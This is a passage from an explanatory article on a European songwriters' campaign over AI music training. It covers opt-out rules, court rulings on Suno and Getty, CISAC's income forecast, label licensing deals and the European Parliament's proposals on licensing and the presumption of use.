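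Rightsholders had trouble knowing how to opt out. The agency website in the LAION case used ordinary language to ban automated downloads, but the Hamburg appeal court required a reservation that machines could interpret. The photographer couldn't show that the ban met this standard in 2021. A new opt-out also doesn't remove a song from a model already trained on it.

The second objection is that nobody can check compliance. In the Suno case, the court found that Suno took the recordings from YouTube even though YouTube had banned crawlers in its robots.txt file and scraping in its terms of use. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* also cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to evade such instructions. A company that ignores a valid opt-out can't rely on the exception, but a songwriter can act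 on the violation only if she finds out about it.

Lindvall's third objection is that co-writers, collecting societies, publishers and labels make opting out "practically impossible". Suppose three people write a song, each with a different publisher and collecting society, and a label owns the recording. Ten people and organisations may then have an interest in opting out.

Songwriters first have to work out who is entitled to opt out. A writer may have transferred the relevant rights to a publisher or a society, and contracts may differ. The European Copyright Society asked the EU to clarify who can opt out, when and where. It also noted that societies and publishers are issuing a growing number of reservations that resemble press releases. These could cover thousands of songs at once, but they might fail under the Hamburg ruling because machines can't interpret them.

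One of the writers could opt out by editing the robots.txt file on her own website, but that wouldn't apply to YouTube, a lyrics site or a fan's upload. If the label opted out for the recording but nobody did so for the song, a company might still train on a cover version. The directive also has no rule on whether an opt-out by only two of the three writers would protect the whole song.

The Suno case shows how much paperwork a lawsuit over just six works can require. According to PPC Land, composers and publishers signed supplementary agreements with GEMA on AI uses between September 2024 and October 2025, and co-authors had to give GEMA further authorisations shortly before the March 2026 hearing. For "Mambo No. 5", GEMA asserted only the arranger's rights in the chorus.

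Split ownership makes licensing difficult too, but when the paperwork is incomplete, a company can't use the song under a permission rule and can under an opt-out rule. Lindvall's objection is therefore mainly about who should bear the burden of a complicated rights system, and it is strong on that point. An individual writer can't realistically place a reservation on every copy of a song. A collecting society could do much of this work if the EU settled on a method that applied to the song wherever it appeared online.

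The opt-out may also conflict with the Berne Convention, which forbids countries to make authors complete formalities before they can exercise their rights. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that the opt-out is such a formality, since an author who does nothing loses control over copying for text and data mining. If courts accepted this argument, better opt-out technology wouldn't resolve the conflict.

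### The same dispute in the UK

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a similar system, with a broad exception for AI training unless rightsholders opted out. Existing UK law allowed text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so the proposal would have required authors to opt out instead of requiring AI companies to get permission.

Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, became one of the best-known opponents. In 2025 she led an attempt in the Lords to make AI companies disclose the works they used. Lindvall quoted her in the 2026 keynote: "Should shopkeepers have to opt out of shoplifters?"

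Kidron's comparison suits the UK proposal better than current EU law. Shoplifting is illegal whether or not a shopkeeper objects, and commercial mining in the UK already required permission. In the EU, Article 4 makes mining legal unless the rightsholder objects, so calling it theft assumes that it is illegal without showing why. As a criticism of policy, the comparison applies to both, because both require owners to act first to protect their work.

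The consultation drew 11,520 responses, most of them against the plan, which the government shelved in a March 2026 report. There is no evidence that Lindvall influenced the decision.

The retreat left the permission rule in place, but the rule has limits. In November 2025, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images in its parameters. The Munich court later found the opposite about Suno's model and music. Part of Getty's case also failed because the training had taken place outside the UK, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A British songwriter with a right to refuse can therefore still have no claim in a UK court if the company trained its model abroad.

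## How does Lindvall think creators should be asked and paid?

Lindvall wants AI companies to get permission before training on creators' work and to pay for it. She does not oppose all use of AI in music. In the June 2026 keynote, she called AI a potentially helpful tool for writers and said, "We are simply against unlicensed AI." She thinks requiring licences would also help honest AI start-ups, which cannot compete with "a shop next door selling stolen goods". Much of her argument's urgency comes from a forecast of what songwriters will lose if nothing changes.

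### Will songwriters lose a quarter of their income?

In August 2025 Lindvall told Creatives Unite that music creators' income "will decrease by 24%" by 2028, at a cost of €10 billion. She took the figures from the *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which the consulting firm PMP Strategy wrote for CISAC, the international umbrella body of collecting societies.

The consultants projected the income that the societies collect for music to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist. They then estimated that AI music would displace up to 30% of digital income and about 22% of income from broadcasting and from live and background music. Together, these losses came to 24% of the projected income in 2028, or €4 billion. The €10 billion is the total loss from 2023 to 2028.

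The displacement rates are informed guesses, which the consultants based on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and other people in the industry, about 50 in all. CISAC's members would handle much of the licensing money, and CISAC wrote that it had commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". The estimate may still be right, but in 2024 there was little evidence to check it against.

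Lindvall also made the forecast sound more certain than it was. PMP Strategy wrote that AI "could put 24% of Music creators' revenues at risk", and the press release, CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024), kept the words "at risk". Her version also left out that the 24% is a comparison with a 2028 without AI, rather than with today. The difference is large:

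| | 2023 | 2028 without generative AI | 2028 with generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collections for music creators | €10 billion | €16 billion | About €12 billion |
| Authors' share of streaming revenue | 8.2% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| Authors' income from streaming | About €3.0 billion | About €4.6 billion | About €3.6 billion |

The amounts in the last row and the €12 billion are calculated from the study's other figures. Even in the pessimistic scenario, collections would grow by about a fifth in five years, before adjusting for inflation.

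Lindvall's other figure, a fall in authors' share of streaming revenue from 8% to "a mere 6%", follows from the assumption that AI music will take a fifth of that revenue by 2028. If authors still get 8% of the remaining four fifths, they will get 6.4% of the total. The fall depends on that assumption, so it is not separate evidence of harm.

So far it is nowhere near that on Deezer. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement, Wendel (2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. But these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts to earn royalties. It does not pay for the fraudulent streams it catches. If the same rate held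 in 2026, genuine listening to AI music would be well under 1% of all streams.

The share is rising, though. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* put it at around 0.5% of streams in 2025. Deezer's figures may also understate the problem on other services, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reported that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Having one such track in a playlist still doesn't show that AI music takes anything close to a fifth of the revenue.

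The societies' income has not fallen either. They collected a record €15.5 billion for all art forms in 2025, up 11.3% (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). About half the growth came from a large American organisation whose figures CISAC included for the first time. The forecast could still be right, because it also assumed growth and placed €4 billion of the €10 billion loss in 2028.

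The worst damage may also be outside streaming. PMP Strategy expected AI to take around 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made background music to broadcasters, advertisers and shops. ECSA's members include composers who live on that work, and Deezer's figures don't measure how they are doing.

### Did songwriters agree to the label deals?

In late 2025 the three major labels, Universal, Warner and Sony, announced licensing deals with the AI music companies Udio, Suno and KLAY. Lindvall had been asking for licences, and ECSA called such agreements "long overdue". But ECSA complained in *Major labels' licensing deals with AI companies* (2025) that Universal and Warner had given very little detail about how writers would consent or be paid, although their deals with Udio and Suno appeared to cover songs as well as recordings.

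ECSA's fear comes from what happened with streaming. The major labels signed early agreements with the streaming platforms, in some cases taking ownership stakes, and music authors now receive less than 10% of streaming revenue. Each major also owns a large publishing business, so the same group can negotiate for both the recording and the song. If it accepts a low price for songs and a high one for recordings, the group loses little, but the songwriter loses income. ECSA therefore wants the two sets of rights treated equally, and it asked competition authorities to look at the deals.

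Lindvall repeated the complaint in June 2026, adding that licensing "shouldn't only be available to those with the muscle to sue". She said most of the deals had followed lawsuits, mostly in the US.

In September 2026 Suno launched a new generation of models in partnership with Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe and said it would retire the older ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The Warner deal gives Suno the right to train on licensed music, according to Boisvert's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026). Smaller catalogues are also getting offers. The AI company Sonilo agreed to compensate artists distributed by Symphonic for training, though Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) noted open questions about royalties and consent.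 Lindvall's claim that only the powerful get licences is therefore less true than it was, but it is still unclear what songwriters will receive. In August, NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) still treated who should be paid, and how, as unsettled.

People within the music industry now disagree over consent. On 22 June 2026 ECSA and around 30 other groups, mostly of managers, artists and songwriters, published *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026). They said major labels and publishers were writing to tell people with existing contracts that they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and were including AI clauses in the standard conditions of new contracts. The coalition demanded that companies stop both practices, let people refuse without penalty, and disclose what percentage of the money goes to the creator, the label and the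 AI company.

The coalition did not name companies or say how many letters had gone out, so the scale is unclear. The point about contracts has some support. Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups* (2026) cited a Billboard report that AI training clauses had begun appearing in record contracts, particularly in Germany and France.

A publisher may be legally entitled to license a song without asking its writer again if the writer transferred the necessary rights. In a letter of 19 June 2025, printed in Complete Music Update's *EU needs "ambitious report" on copyright and AI* (2025), ECSA and 12 other groups accepted authorisation by a third party only if creators had "expressly and knowingly transferred" that right. Hardly anyone who signed a publishing contract in 2005 knowingly transferred the right to train a music generator, although a court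 might still read a broadly worded contract as transferring it.

Lindvall holds labels to the same rule as AI companies. In an interview for the Music Council's *Voices on Generative AI*, she said labels need the consent of writers and producers before they use AI to take tracks apart for remixing. Her position is consistent, because a letter that opts songwriters in by default leaves them with much the same burden as the opt-out in EU law.

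### What would Parliament's proposals change?

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution steered by Axel Voss that backed much of what ECSA had asked for. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI and copyright* that MEPs had sided with the cultural sector against the arguments of technology companies. In an ECSA press release (2026), Lindvall welcomed the result as "an important step" and urged the Commission to propose a new legal framework.

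The resolution has no legal force, as Mazzantini (2026) noted. Only the Commission can propose the law that Parliament wants, and it can decline. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) is also less decisive than its supporters suggest, because MEPs call for an additional legal framework in one paragraph but ask in another for an urgent assessment "without presupposing the need for legislative revision".

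Three of Parliament's proposals are central to Lindvall's campaign. One is collective licensing, in which an AI company would license a whole catalogue from a society such as GEMA or STIM. Lindvall favours this because a writer with a few album tracks cannot negotiate alone with Suno. Parliament asked the Commission to help set up voluntary agreements of this kind for each sector, open to individual creators and small firms.

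Parliament also wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI service sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and wants services that violate that law kept off the market. Within the EU, this would remove the obstacle Getty faced in London, which was that the training took place abroad. It would be a big legal step because copyright normally applies country by country. It would also go further than the AI Act's requirement to have a copyright policy.

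The remaining proposal is a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a work counts as used in training unless the AI company proves otherwise. Suppose a songwriter suspects that a company trained its music generator on one of her album tracks. Under Parliament's version, her claim might go like this:

1. She shows that she holds rights in the song and that the company offers the generator in the EU.
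2. The court checks whether the company has met the transparency duties that Parliament wants. If it has, there is no presumption, and she has to prove the use herself.
3. If it has not, the court presumes that the company used her song.
4. The company can try to rebut this, for instance with complete training records in which the song does not appear.
5. If that fails, the court treats the song as used. The company can still argue that the use was lawful, because it had a licence or because the text-and-data-mining exception applied.
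6. If she wins, the company pays her reasonable legal costs as well as any compensation.

The third step would help her most, because today she needs evidence that only the company has. How often a court would reach that step depends on how much companies must disclose. In the preamble, MEPs called for an itemised list of every protected work, which would go far beyond the present training-data summary. In a later paragraph, they asked the Commission to take "due account" of trade secrets.

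The fifth step limits the presumption, which settles whether the company used the song but not whether it needed permission. If the EU Court of Justice confirms that the exception covers training, a songwriter who never opted out could prove that the company used the song and still lose the case.

In a letter to MEPs on Voss's draft, ECSA had originally backed a harsher rule, an irrebuttable presumption, which would have made step four impossible. A company would have lost on this point even with records proving that it never used the song. The adopted version is easier to defend, because the harsher rule would have punished secrecy rather than helped establish what happened.

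The European Commission replied formally in July 2026 with its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), which welcomed the resolution but promised no new law. The Commission is preparing a review of the Copyright Directive and will "explore" measures to make licensing easier and give rightsholders more information. It will also investigate ways to strengthen their position in enforcement, and it is finishing a study of a register that could recognise opted-out works by their digital fingerprints. In the reply, the Commission does not mention the presumption or respond to the proposal on training abroad.

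### Can creators be paid without being asked?

Creators can be paid without being asked for consent. Under compulsory payment of the kind Martin Senftleben prefers, even songwriters who had never heard of an AI company could receive money, but none could refuse to let their work be used for training.

ECSA wants consent to come first. In the June 2025 letter, the coalition asked for an opt-in, with "prior explicit and informed authorisation" for any use in training, and treated payment as a condition of the resulting licence. In its own letter on the draft report, ECSA also opposed a dedicated exception for AI training, arguing that it would undermine a licensing market. Parliament similarly insisted that rightsholders remain free to refuse, and it rejected a global licence in return for a flat-rate payment.

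Prior consent works for future training, but nobody can now give it for a model trained in 2024. For past uses, Lindvall supported the call in Voss's draft for the Commission to immediately require providers to pay. She did not explain how this fits with a right to refuse. The payment makes most sense as compensation for past use, and Parliament's preamble adds that a new licence should not count as redress for that use. The adopted text is weaker than the draft, since in it Parliament only asks the Commission to examine whether there is "a possible solution".

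Collective licensing is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the demand for consent. It lets a company license millions of songs at once, but the coalition of June 2026 wants each person to agree "actively and specifically" to each purpose and to know how to withdraw. If a society had to ask its members about every model, collective licensing would lose much of its advantage. The society could instead ask them once about defined uses, such as training a music generator for a fixed period, and leave out the songs of those who refuse. Withdrawal would remain a problem for models already trained.

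### Who would pay, and how would societies divide the money?

The practical objections concern cost. A developer that must license everything has to find each song's owners, which is difficult because music credits are incomplete. Large companies can afford lawyers and catalogues more easily than start-ups, so strict rules might protect the biggest AI companies from competition. A presumption of use would add to the burden on a small firm with poor records, even if it had never used the song. Parliament acknowledged the risk and asked for a licensing process without "disproportionate administrative burdens".

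Lindvall's reply about the shop next door is somewhat persuasive here, because free copying also puts small firms that pay at a disadvantage. The few that do pay included, among PMP Strategy's examples from 2024, Jen, a music generator trained on licensed catalogues, and Genario, a screenwriting tool with a licence from a French authors' society. But Jen had no licence with creators' representatives, which supports Lindvall's point that a licensed catalogue does not guarantee anything for the writers. A fee set as a share of revenue would be easier for a start-up to afford than a large upfront payment.

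Dividing the money may be harder than collecting it. Suppose a company pays €50 million a year for 50 million songs. Equal shares would come to €1 per song, which several co-writers and publishers might then have to split. If a society paid according to popularity, the writers of hits would get most of the money. Paying according to each song's influence on the output sounds fairer, but the model's parameters don't record which songs shaped a particular output.

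Collecting societies can reply that they already divide lump sums from broadcasters, bars and shops using imperfect rules. Lindvall wants them to provide "appropriate and proportionate remuneration to all creators—big and small". But a proportionate payment to a small creator could be very small, especially if she is right that AI companies have taken all the music available online.

Licence fees might not cover the losses that Lindvall fears, either. PMP Strategy expected AI music services to earn about €4 billion in 2028, roughly as much as it thought creators could lose that year. If the services paid a quarter of their revenue for songs, societies would collect about €1 billion. In its 2025 letter, the coalition asked for payment on a model's output as well as its training. That could bring in more, because PMP Strategy valued the whole market for AI-generated music at €16 billion. Much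 of that money would go to streaming platforms and other businesses that use the music, so songwriters would need a claim on them as well as on the companies that train the models.
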